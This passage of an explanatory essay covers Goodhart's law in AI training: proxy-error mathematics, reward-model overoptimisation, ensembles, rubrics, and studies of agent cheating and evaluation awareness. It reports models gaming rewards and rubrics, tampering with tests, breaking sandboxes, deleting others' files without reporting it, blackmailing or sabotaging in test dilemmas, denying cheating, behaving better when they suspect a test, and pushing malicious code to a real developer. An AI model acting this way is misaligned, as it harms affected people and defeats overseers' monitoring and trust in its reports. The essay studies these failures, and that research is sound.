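| Strong | The goal falls to its minimum |

The case where G and ξ are both normal is benign, and the exponential plateau is weak. The power-law case is also weak by these definitions, because the goal falls back to 0.5 and not to 0. But El-Mhamdi and Hoang had used "strong" for any case in which further selection harms the goal, and by that standard the power-law case is strong. Their broader use is more helpful for deciding when to stop, since a fall from 0.96 to 0.60 is a real loss even if the goal never reaches its minimum.

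As long as the discrepancy between the proxy and the goal is independent of the goal, selection can't push the expected value of the goal below the unselected average. *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, a blog post that later became part of an academic paper, calls it "catastrophic" when the goal returns to that average. A commenter objected that ending where you started isn't very bad. The reply was that, for a company training an AI model, this would leave the model no better aligned than before training.

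### When the discrepancy depends on the goal

Independence is a strong assumption. Another commenter on the same post gave the example of an expert who judges research proposals. The expert's opinion is normally a good guide to quality, but not if a proposal contains extremely clever manipulation, and it would be strange to treat the resulting error as random noise.

Some kinds of dependence do little damage. Majka and El-Mhamdi study the case where G and ξ are jointly normal, so the average discrepancy can shift with the goal but its spread cannot. As long as the goal varies more than the discrepancy, raising the threshold still does not harm the goal. If the discrepancy varies more and moves strongly against the goal, raising the threshold can lower the goal without limit. But in that case the proxy is negatively correlated with the goal from the start, and it is hard to see why anyone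 would choose it.

Optimisation is more dangerous when bad options have noisier scores than good ones. Arbital's ten actions, five of them bad and wildly misjudged, were a small example. Gui and colleagues prove that when errors are normally distributed and most spread out among options with below-average goal values, enough selection gives a worse result than choosing at random. In one of their simulations where this happened, the proxy still ranked 83% of pairs of options correctly.

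Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, give a formula for when this starts to matter. They consider an AI system that writes N answers to a problem, each either right or wrong, and a reward model, which is a model trained to score answers. Suppose the scores of right answers have a higher mean, μ_c, but the scores of wrong answers have a larger standard deviation, σ_w. With few answers the higher mean wins, and with many the larger spread wins. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right answer at roughly

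N* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)]

If right answers score 1 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers score 0 with a standard deviation of 1.5, N* is about 7. Reducing the wrong answers' standard deviation to 1.25 raises N* to about 3,000. So if a proxy scores bad options modestly more consistently, it can be safe to optimise it much harder.

Making a proxy more accurate for some options, and no less accurate for any, can give much worse results under heavy selection. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes a normally distributed goal and a proxy with normal error whose standard deviation is 2. If every option has this error, stronger selection raises the expected goal without limit. Suppose the proxy is then made exactly right for all options more than one standard deviation from the average, while the error stays the same for the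 rest. Very high scores now come almost entirely from mediocre options, because only their scores can still be raised by error, and the expected goal no longer grows without limit. The paper gives its limit as 0, but the correct value is 1, because the better mediocre options need less error to reach a high score.

An example from Majka and El-Mhamdi seems to overturn the usual view of heavy tails, because a lighter tail makes the goal fall faster. The goal has an average of 1 and a minimum of 0, and options with a low goal value tend to have the largest errors. The errors are heavy-tailed, with a parameter b that makes the tail lighter as it increases. If η is the smallest possible error, the expected goal at a high threshold m is about (η/m)^(b−1), so the outcome is strong. When m is 100 times η, the expected goal is about 0.0001 with b = 3 and about 0.00000001 with b = 5. When the errors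 are independent of the goal, a lighter tail does less harm.

How surprising this is depends on how one measures optimisation pressure. In their example, the share of options that pass a high threshold m is also about (η/m)^(b−1), so reaching a threshold of 100 takes about 10,000 options with b = 3 and about 100 million with b = 5. For the same amount of search, the two discrepancies leave the goal at about the same level. The lighter tail (b = 5) is therefore worse for someone who searches until an option reaches a target score, but no worse for someone who searches a fixed number of options. In either case, a lighter tail does not protect the goal when the largest errors belong to the worst options.

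El-Mhamdi and Hoang's worst case combines both problems. The discrepancy between the proxy and the goal averages zero and has the same variance for every value of the goal, but its tail gets heavier as the goal gets worse. As the threshold rises, the expected goal falls without limit. An official who checked the average and variance of the proxy's error at every level of the goal would not detect the problem.

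### Penalising distance from the starting point

AI developers often limit optimisation with a penalty. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a reward model on people's ratings of a language model's answers, then train the language model to get high scores from it. The reward model is only a proxy, and it is most reliable for answers like the ones people rated. So developers subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the language model moves away from its original behaviour.

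The usual penalty is based on the KL divergence, which uses the ratio of an answer's probability under the new model to its probability under the original model. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the new model's answers.

Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors have a heavy tail. Suppose the original model's chance of giving an answer whose error exceeds t is 1/t³. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a billion answers. A new model could give such answers one time in a hundred and otherwise behave exactly as before. Its average reward would rise by at least about 10. The bad answers would be ten million times more likely, but the logarithm of ten million is about 16, and it applies to 1% of answers. The new model's KL divergence from the original is therefore only about 0.15.

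The model can do even better by making its errors rarer and more extreme. If it gives answers with errors above a million one time in 100,000, its average reward still rises by about 10, and the KL divergence drops to about 0.0003. This process has no limit, so some models have an enormous average reward and almost no penalty. If the goal has a light tail, such a small change in behaviour can barely alter it, however much the reward rises.

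With lighter tails the penalty works, because extreme errors are so rare that making them common requires a large KL divergence. If the chance of an error above t were e^(−t), producing errors above 1,000 in one answer out of a hundred would require a KL divergence of about 10. If the errors followed the standard normal curve, the divergence would be about 5,000. Kwa and colleagues also prove that when the goal has no upper limit and the errors are light-tailed and independent of it, gradually relaxing the penalty raises the goal without limit.

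Their result shows that bad solutions exist but doesn't show that training will find them. They think it more likely that the reward and the KL divergence would both keep growing, which might still lead to better results on the goal. In the discussion of an earlier version, *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a commenter argued that answers with such extreme rewards would have to turn up during training and would be easy to spot as outliers. Kwa agreed that this was fair and changed the claim that detecting the problem from the model's behaviour was "impossible" to say that it was "difficult". He still worried about future training methods in which people can't inspect the rewards.

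A different penalty can close this loophole. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, recommend the chi-squared divergence (χ²), which averages the increase in likelihood itself and not its logarithm. In the example above it is about 100,000 for the first trick and 100 million for the second, so the more extreme trick now costs more. If r is the correlation between proxy and goal under the original behaviour, and gains are in standard deviations, they prove that

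gain in G ≥ [gain in M − √((1 − r²)χ²)] / r

With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 2 and a χ² of 4, the goal must have improved by at least 1. If χ² is 16, the formula guarantees only that the goal hasn't fallen by more than 0.5. The guarantee needs no assumption about tails, but estimating r requires some knowledge of the goal. Keeping χ² small also rules out large changes, so the method is most useful when the original model is already good. Laidlaw and colleagues tested it on RLHF, with a larger reward model standing in for the goal. The original model scored 16.4. Training with no penalty lowered the score to 9.2, a KL penalty raised it to 16.8 and a chi-squared penalty raised it to 16.9. The two penalties would be expected to perform this similarly if the errors were not heavy-tailed.

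Picking the best of N answers has some of this protection built in, because it can't make any answer more than N times as likely as before. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) finds that this method avoids the severe failure that a KL penalty allows, at least for a class of heavy tails lighter than power laws. For those tails, the average reward grows only as a power of log N, which limits how far the proxy can diverge from the goal but doesn't guarantee that the goal improves.

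### What can be estimated

These results all depend on the tail of ξ, and calculating ξ requires knowing G. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) concludes that nobody can predict the point where harm begins, and argues for a limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI. The paper is right that there is no general way to predict that point, but partial evidence is often available.

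The tail of the proxy is the easiest to examine. Kwa and colleagues looked at the scores that two open reward models gave to tens of thousands of texts, some random and some written by a language model. They also searched for texts with unusually high scores. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, with one ambiguous case, and the search found nothing extreme enough to overcome a KL penalty. They take this as a strong sign that the errors are light-tailed too, because it would be unusual for the proxy M to have a light tail if the goal G and the error ξ both had heavy ones.

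El-Mhamdi and Hoang think this may well happen in practice. If a reward model scores answers from 0 to 10 and gives a 9 to an answer that would cause harm worth −10,000, the discrepancy is 10,009, even though the score is not extreme. When the goal can go very badly wrong, the tail of ξ mostly reflects the harms that the proxy misses, and studying the scores alone won't reveal it. This seems the stronger argument wherever rare disasters are possible. Light-tailed scores also don't rule out dependence between the error and the goal. Kwa and colleagues use this dependence to explain why other researchers have measured declines in quality under heavy optimisation.

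Gui and colleagues suggest looking at the scores of answers that are known to be wrong. These all have the same G, so their scores vary only because ξ varies. A plot of how quickly high scores become rare among them gives an idea of how heavy the tail of ξ is. This works for maths problems and computer programs, where someone can check the answer, but is harder for essays or advice.

They also propose a more direct test, which ranks the answers to each problem by score and compares how often the top-ranked answers are correct with how often all the answers are. If the top 1% are correct less often than average, selecting hard enough to pick mostly from that group will do harm. They use half of the data to choose a limit on how many answers to choose from, and the other half to check that the limit helps. When one reward model could see only the answers to a set of maths problems, and not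 the questions, its top 1% were correct 3 percentage points less often than average. Picking the highest-scoring of 4 answers worked best, and by 256 answers the share correct had fallen by 6 points. When the model could also see the questions, its top 1% were correct more often than average and there was no clear decline. Across a larger set of public data, failures of this kind were rare and all occurred in programming tasks.

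This test needs the correct answers for a sample of cases. Yano and colleagues try to do without them. They model the scores as a mixture of two normal distributions, treat the one with the higher mean as the right answers, and calculate N* from the fit. This takes little enough computation to run while the system is working. But the method relies on right answers scoring higher on average and on neither distribution having a heavy tail, and these assumptions are among the most important to check.

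Testing a proxy on 500 options per problem gives very little information about how well it will pick the best of 50,000, because a test can't rule out problems that appear only with more options. Gui and colleagues show that a flaw confined to the top fraction δ of scores has almost no effect until the number of options, N, approaches 1/δ. In their simulations, results were still improving steadily with one heavy-tailed error at N = 512, the largest value they tried, although the theory guarantees an eventual decline.

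Searching more options for higher proxy scores doesn't necessarily require many more judgements of the goal. An examiner could score a million options with the proxy and carefully judge only the top hundred, along with a small random sample for comparison. Scoring more options takes more work, but the number of judgements can stay the same. The judgements have to be right, however, and the options with the highest scores may also be the ones the examiner is most likely to misjudge.

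## Do richer measures stop AI systems from gaming their training?

AI developers can test whether richer measures reduce gaming by training the same language model against a small reward model, a larger one or five at once, and comparing the results. Nobody can make a similar comparison for Britain's 1971 banking reform by rerunning it with a better measure of money.

In RLHF, the reward model usually learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. Reward hacking happens when the language model then learns to produce answers that score well without being good.

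### A large model in place of people

To see when optimisation starts to harm the goal, researchers need to know G for every answer, and asking people each time costs too much. Gao, Schulman and Hilton got round this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) by treating the scores from one large reward model as the true values of G. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of the results. Finally, they optimised a language model against each of these proxies and tracked the gold score.

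They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n sampling picks the highest-scoring of n answers. Reinforcement learning gradually changes the language model itself so that high-scoring answers become more likely. They measured how far each method had gone by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, with natural logarithms, so d is about 2.4 when n is 1,000 and about 3.2 when n is 60,000.

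Under both methods the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. If R is the gain in gold score since the start, these curves fit the results:

- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The researchers estimated α and β separately for each reward model. Broadly, α reflects how quickly answers improve at first, and β reflects how soon the improvement runs out. The researchers chose the best-of-n curve after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted results up to n = 60,000 well.

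Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). The gain falls to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gain is βd. This curve falls more gently, reaching zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance.

The β term separates these results from the harmless case of normal errors. In the earlier table for a proxy with a correlation of 0.8, the winner's expected goal is between 1.04 and 1.08 times d in every row, which is almost a straight line, with β close to zero and no peak. Gao and colleagues likewise argue that ordinary noise can't explain a fall in the gold score. They attribute the fall mostly to extremal Goodhart, because heavy optimisation produces answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example,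 if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy will keep rewarding length even when extra length no longer helps.

Larger reward models had a lower β. Suppose α is 1 and a larger model lowers β from 0.5 to 0.4 (round numbers, not fitted ones). The best-of-n peak moves from d = 1 to 1.25, and the gain there rises by a quarter. The reinforcement learning peak moves from about d = 2.7 to 4.5, and the gain there rises by about a third. Lowering β again, to 0.3, would move that peak to about 10.3.

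Whether the returns to size diminish depends on how one counts them. β fell roughly logarithmically with size, so going from 300 million parameters to 3 billion lowered it by about as much as going from 3 million to 30 million, but took a hundred times as many extra parameters. Under reinforcement learning, however, equal cuts in β postpone the peak by larger and larger amounts. Increasing the measuring model's capacity still helped throughout the range tested.

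More data also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Training on the same comparisons four times made no difference, but training once on four times as many gave much better results, so the improvement came from new information about the goal.

Developers can also collect new comparisons during training and retrain the reward model on the language model's current answers. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the total distance d into k equal rounds, each with a fresh reward model, would increase the final gain by βd log k. Going from one round to two would help as much as going from two to four. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, which they did not test, and they expect the formula to become inaccurate when the rounds get very short.

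They also tried a larger language model, with 6 billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion. It had less to gain from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was nearly the same, so the more capable model did not exploit the proxy more. However, the researchers said that neither model was capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately. Current systems are, and the researchers warned that the curves might not hold for systems with that ability.

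The gold model is a weak point in the design because it was the same kind of model as the proxies and may have shared their errors. The experiment also leaves out any difference between the answers people choose and the answers that are good for them. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, split its human comparisons in half and trained a 52-billion-parameter reward model on each half. It optimised against one and used the other as a check, in place of a gold model. The check catches mistakes specific to one half of the data, but a mistake that both models make will look like an improvement.

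Some newer methods train the language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model, but they have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits these methods well, with verdicts from the language model GPT-4 as a stand-in for the goal. In the same study, correcting for length, the best-known loophole, changed the trade-off between quality and distance from the original model, but it did not prevent the eventual decline and may have made it worse.

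### Several reward models at once

Some of a reward model's mistakes arise by chance during training, so reward models trained separately should make somewhat different mistakes. Researchers therefore began scoring answers with a group of reward models, called an ensemble. How well this works depends on how researchers combine the scores and how many of the models share a flaw.

Suppose five reward models each give a decent answer 4 out of 10. A worse answer deserves a 3, but any model with a certain flaw gives it a 9. The worse answer wins if its combined score is above 4.

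| Models with the flaw | Average score | Median score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 4.2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 of 5 | 6.6 | 9 | 3 |
| 5 of 5 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The average fails if one of the five models has the flaw, the median if three do, and the lowest score only if all five do. But when the lowest score is used, a single model that scores too low can cause a good answer to be rated poorly.

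In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) compared single reward models with cautious ensembles, using a gold model as the goal. The ensembles either took their members' lowest score or subtracted a penalty when the members disagreed. In some runs, the researchers flipped a quarter of the training labels because people often disagree. For best-of-n sampling, the cautious ensembles almost eliminated the decline in the gold score and improved the final result by up to 70%. For reinforcement learning, the ensembles always reduced the decline, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it.

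*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) was less encouraging. It found that ensembles of reward models reduced gaming, but some gaming survived in every ensemble because all the members made the same mistake. For example, language models learned to turn their answers into lists, which every reward model scored highly. The reward models gave similar scores to ordinary answers, but very different scores once a language model had been optimised against one of them. Ensembles worked better when their members had differed from the start of training rather than only in the final stage.

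The two studies are more compatible than their titles suggest. An ensemble removes errors that its members don't share, just as averaging several school tests removes the luck of the day, but it can't remove a preference for lists that every member learned from people's choices. In Coste and colleagues' experiment, the gold model supplied the labels, so the proxies had fewer chances to learn a shared preference that the experiment would count as a mistake.

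Scoring with five models also takes about five times as much compute as scoring with one, and making them differ from the start of training takes far more. A later paper, *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024), reduced the scoring compute by averaging the parameters of several reward models into one model that took no more compute to run than an ordinary one. A language model trained with it beat one trained with an ordinary reward model in 79.4% of comparisons. This is good evidence that combining reward models can help, though merging them makes it impossible to see where they disagree.

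### Rubrics and rewards in several parts

While an ensemble uses several models to answer the same question, a rubric uses one model to answer several, such as whether a medical answer mentions the main danger signs, gives the correct dose and tells the patient when to see a doctor. A second language model marks each item, and the marks become the reward.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics of this kind to train a small language model on medical and scientific questions. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with marking criteria written by doctors, the model did up to about 30% better than one trained with a single overall rating. Letting the judge read the whole rubric and give one mark worked better than adding up fixed weights for each item. But HealthBench also uses rubrics, so a model that had learned to satisfy rubrics without giving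 better advice might do well on it too.

A long rubric can still have loopholes. Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, built a collection of more than 10,000 rubrics and found that their model soon learned to game them. It opened answers by praising the user's question and closed them by describing how thorough the answer had been. After studying these early runs, the researchers added a rubric against such tricks to later stages of training, and they report that training then became more stable. The visible tricks declined, but the study doesn't establish whether less visible ones replaced them.

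Rules that cancel the reward outright have another drawback, similar to the problem with California's school awards. If a judge wrongly applies each rule to 2% of good answers, and the errors are independent, ten rules will cancel the reward for about 18% of good answers. Developers can reduce this loss by using a more accurate judge, or by having a broken rule lower the reward instead of cancelling it.

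Interactions between the parts of a reward are another difficulty. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) combined several simpler rewards and found that each has a threshold beyond which increasing it stops being useful, and that this threshold depends on how closely the reward is correlated with the others. A developer who finds the threshold for each part separately may therefore get the thresholds wrong for the combination. The researchers stopped rewarding further increases in a part once it had passed its threshold. This adds a setting for each part, and finding the right settings requires some independent measure of quality.

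Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chasing the Tail* that over-optimisation depends mainly on whether a reward distinguishes excellent answers from very good ones, since a heavily optimised model produces few others. To add detail at that end of the scale, they wrote their rubrics by comparing strong and varied answers, and these rubrics held up substantially better under optimisation. Ten rubric items that separate bad answers from average ones would do little for a model whose answers are all well above average. This matches the mathematics of the previous section, where proxies with the same overall accuracy gave very different results among the top scorers.

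### Training on cases like the test

Developers who find a model misbehaving in a test can write thousands of similar cases and train the model to behave well in them. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied how well this works. The tests put Claude Sonnet 4, an older Anthropic model, in fictional dilemmas where it could reach its objective by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. On average, it did so 22% of the time.

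Training the model on about 10,000 similar cases in which it resisted the temptation lowered the rate at which it gave in, but only to 15%. Examples in which the model also discussed its values and the ethics of the situation worked much better. A different set of examples, in which a person faces the dilemma and asks the model for advice, did as well with far less data.

| Training examples | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour on the test |
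|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Test-like cases, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like cases, good behaviour and reasons | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more cases | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice examples matched the largest set of test-like cases with about one twenty-eighth as many tokens (words or parts of words).

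The two approaches differed more on separate automated audits, which looked for misbehaviour in other kinds of situation. Training on test-like cases did not reduce misbehaviour there, but the model trained on advice did better. Kutasov and colleagues call training on test-like cases risky because it makes problems harder to detect without doing much to remove them. Anthropic's released models provide similar evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had been trained on test-like cases, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

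The simple lesson needed less training text than the long list of cases, but its advice examples took a lot of work to prepare. The complexity had moved from the number of cases to the preparation of each one. The researchers divided Anthropic's constitution, a long statement of how Claude should behave and why, into sections. For each section, they had Claude write a dilemma, revise it, draft a reply and then rewrite the reply to fit the constitution. When they left out the final rewrite, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, nearly as bad as with no training.

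Related work found that the effect of training examples also depends on earlier training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the values they should have, then on examples of good behaviour. Two models trained on identical examples could end up with different values because the earlier documents differed. If so, developers can't judge a set of examples without considering the rest of the training.

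None of this shows that such training stops reward hacking. Kutasov and colleagues say they do not believe their methods would prevent it in training environments that encourage it. If a programming task gives full marks to a model that alters the tests, the reward still needs fixing.

### Do the remaining errors spread out?

A commenter on an AI forum predicts that when repairs like these close the simple routes to a high score, the optimiser will find more complicated ones. The commenter expects the total error to shrink, provided that developers don't also optimise harder, but to spread over more dimensions, which would make it harder to model and possibly more harmful. The commenter calls this "recursive Goodhart".

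One of the prediction's two parts is nearly guaranteed by arithmetic. Suppose the discrepancy ξ comes from five independent flaws in a reward model. Excessive length contributes a variance of 16 and the other four flaws contribute 1 each, for a total of 20. A common way to count the effective number of dimensions is to square the total and divide by the sum of the squares, which gives 400/260, or about 1.5, because length dominates. If developers reduce length's variance to 1 and nothing else changes, the total falls to 5 and the effective number of dimensions rises to 5. The error is now more spread out, even though the optimiser has found no new way to exploit the reward model.

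The other flaws may grow after the repair. If each of the four doubled to 2, the total would be 9 and the effective number of dimensions would be about 4.8. This measure of spread is almost the same in the harmless case, so a fair test has to measure each flaw before and after the repair.

An experiment could build on Gao and colleagues' design. Researchers would optimise a language model against a proxy, find the proxy's largest flaw by comparing its scores with the gold scores, and repair it. They would repeat this many times, always starting from the original language model and using the same amount of optimisation. A second group of models would get the same extra training data without targeted repairs, to show the effect of more data alone. After each round, the researchers would record the total error, the size of each known flaw, the gold score, and how long auditors who couldn't see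 the gold score took to find the biggest remaining problem. If the hypothesis is right, the total error will fall while untouched flaws grow and auditors take longer. If untouched flaws stay the same size, the repairs are just making the remaining error smaller and more varied.

The existing experiments test this only indirectly, and their results conflict. The failed length correction fits the idea that optimisation pressure moves elsewhere, but the total damage did not shrink as the hypothesis predicts. Ensembles offer some evidence against the hypothesis, because they remove the errors peculiar to each member but leave those that all members share, so the remaining error may be concentrated in a few obvious habits, such as writing lists. In the Claude experiments, misbehaviour outside the test did not change. This made it harder to detect from the test score, but nothing suggests that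 the repair increased it. In Gao and colleagues' results, a larger reward model improved the gold score, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that richer measures lead to worse hidden harm, at least for the language models of 2022.

The prediction is more plausible when the optimiser can work out what the measure responds to. For instance, training a model to satisfy a monitor can teach it to hide misbehaviour as well as to avoid it.

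### Cheating rates in late 2026

Current models still cheat, though some do so rarely. In July 2026, AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, reported on tests in which it gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic cybersecurity tasks with clear rules. It counted a run as cheating if the model went outside the scope of the task or did something the rules explicitly prohibited. None of the instructions encouraged cheating. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4. Models looked up solutions on the internet, attacked systems that weren't targets and checked whether the test software had leaked the answers.

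AISI treats the cheating rates as lower limits because the automated monitor that counted cases may have missed some. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that most models would not admit to cheating when asked. Models sometimes cheated despite knowing the rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes how GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about a prohibited action and then carried it out anyway. AISI also warns that a constant cheating rate could hide a growing problem if more capable models cheat in ways that are harder to detect.

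More recent figures come from Gray Swan, a security company that launched a public tracker at the start of December 2026. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The company keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them. These are some of the results for 20 models:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
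|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives an example of what counts as cheating. An agent asked to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. The agent met the measure by freeing the space, but no one would have wanted it done that way.

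The low rates for the best models are strong evidence that capable agents can be trained without frequent cheating. The range within Google, from 8.0% to 62.8%, suggests that a developer's choices matter a great deal. But the tracker compares finished models, and developers don't publish full details of their rewards, so we can't tell whether OpenAI's models cheat less because their training used more measures, better ones, or less optimisation against bad ones. AISI's July figures can't be used as the start of a trend either, because its tasks and definition of cheating were different.

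### When a model suspects a test

Anthropic compared an earlier and a later model of its own in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment that should keep an AI system away from everything outside it. The company counted how often each model used files or login details from outside. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a fall from 39% of scenarios for Claude Mythos 5 to 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with additional safeguards. The 4.1% in Gray Swan's tests is therefore a rough outside check, and it is also low.

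AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that when AISI examined a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its score is an inaccurate proxy for its behavior elsewhere, and adding more scenarios of the same kind will not reveal the discrepancy.

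A low rate of misbehaviour is hard to interpret when the model very often suspects a test. As an illustration, suppose that the model also suspected a test in 96% of Anthropic's sandbox scenarios, a figure taken from a different test. If it never broke out in those, all of the 3.1% would come from the remaining 4%, and it would have broken out in about 78% of the scenarios it took to be real. If suspicion made no difference, the rate in those scenarios would be 3.1%. The test result is compatible with both rates.

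Evidence suggests that some models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, describes experiments by Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception. Removing a model's awareness of being tested increased its covert harmful behaviour, and adding awareness reduced it. Models in these experiments searched for files with names like "grader.py" and reasoned about what the grader would reward. Awareness rose from 1–2% in an older Claude model to 20.6% in experimental models trained with reinforcement learning, so training that rewards good scores may encourage models to think about how they are scored.

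Counting how often a model mentions a test can miss much of its awareness that it is being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI results for Claude Opus 4.6, which correctly identified tests 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. Yet it disclosed its suspicion in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%, so anyone who relied on what the models wrote would have concluded that awareness was falling.

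Anthropic therefore also looks at activity inside the model. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, internal evidence linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that the company gives almost no estimate of how awareness changes those choices. This is a good objection, because a model that suspects a test might be more careful, solve the task differently, or take risks it thinks are harmless. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists as a limitation that awareness may be more common than the company believes.

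Awareness is unlikely to explain the whole fall in sandbox-breaking. Awareness that affected a choice rose by 8 percentage points between Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, while the sandbox-breaking rate fell by 36 points between Mythos 5 and 5.2. Better training probably accounts for part of the improvement. But the comparison involves different tests and slightly different models, and the same amount of awareness could have a stronger effect in a newer model. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagreed in October about whether models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better because of training or awareness.

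Their disagreement followed an incident in which Mythos 5, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, tried to get malicious code accepted by a real developer who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the situation in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model seems to think nothing is real. Good behaviour should count for less in that situation, because a model that wrongly dismisses real people as simulated could also behave well only when it expects someone to be checking.

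Developers could learn more by running the same sandbox test several times, with the model's awareness of being tested reduced, unchanged and increased. If misbehaviour stayed near 3% throughout, the fall from 39% would be much more convincing. Records of ordinary use would also help, because users are not usually running tests. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents, with 217 classed as reward hacking, 87 as faking a metric and 45 as tampering with tests. The reports are unverified, and an AI system classified them. The collection also has no count of the times agents did their work properly, so it can't provide a rate to compare with the laboratory results.

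## Must a controller be as complex as what it controls?

Several reward models together catch mistakes that one alone would miss, and a school test that covers more subjects leaves fewer for teachers to neglect. An older and more general argument is that such repairs have to be complex, because a simple controller can't correct all the faults of a system that can go wrong in many ways. The argument comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines, animals and organisations. It is mainly the work of W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, whose papers on it include *Requisite Variety and Its Implications* (1958).

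### Ashby's law of requisite variety

In cybernetics, variety is the number of distinct states a system can take, or the number of distinct responses a controller can make. According to Ashby's law, the variety of outcomes can't be less than the variety of disturbances divided by the variety of responses.

Suppose sunshine and crowding would leave an office from 1 to 9 degrees too warm, in whole degrees. The manager's cooler has three settings, which take off 2, 5 or 8 degrees. The table gives the remaining error for each combination, with her best choice in bold.

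| Degrees too warm | Low setting (−2) | Medium setting (−5) | High setting (−8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **−1** | −4 | −7 |
| 2 | **0** | −3 | −6 |
| 3 | **+1** | −2 | −5 |
| 4 | +2 | **−1** | −4 |
| 5 | +3 | **0** | −3 |
| 6 | +4 | **+1** | −2 |
| 7 | +5 | +2 | **−1** |
| 8 | +6 | +3 | **0** |
| 9 | +7 | +4 | **+1** |

With nine levels of heat and three settings, the manager can reduce the outcomes to three, but no fewer. Each setting gives a particular outcome at only one level of heat, so three settings can give that outcome at no more than three levels. Nine levels therefore produce at least three outcomes. To hold the room at exactly the right temperature, the manager would need nine settings, one for each level.

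Variety is often easier to handle in bits, its logarithm to base 2, because the division then becomes a subtraction. *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the formula

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

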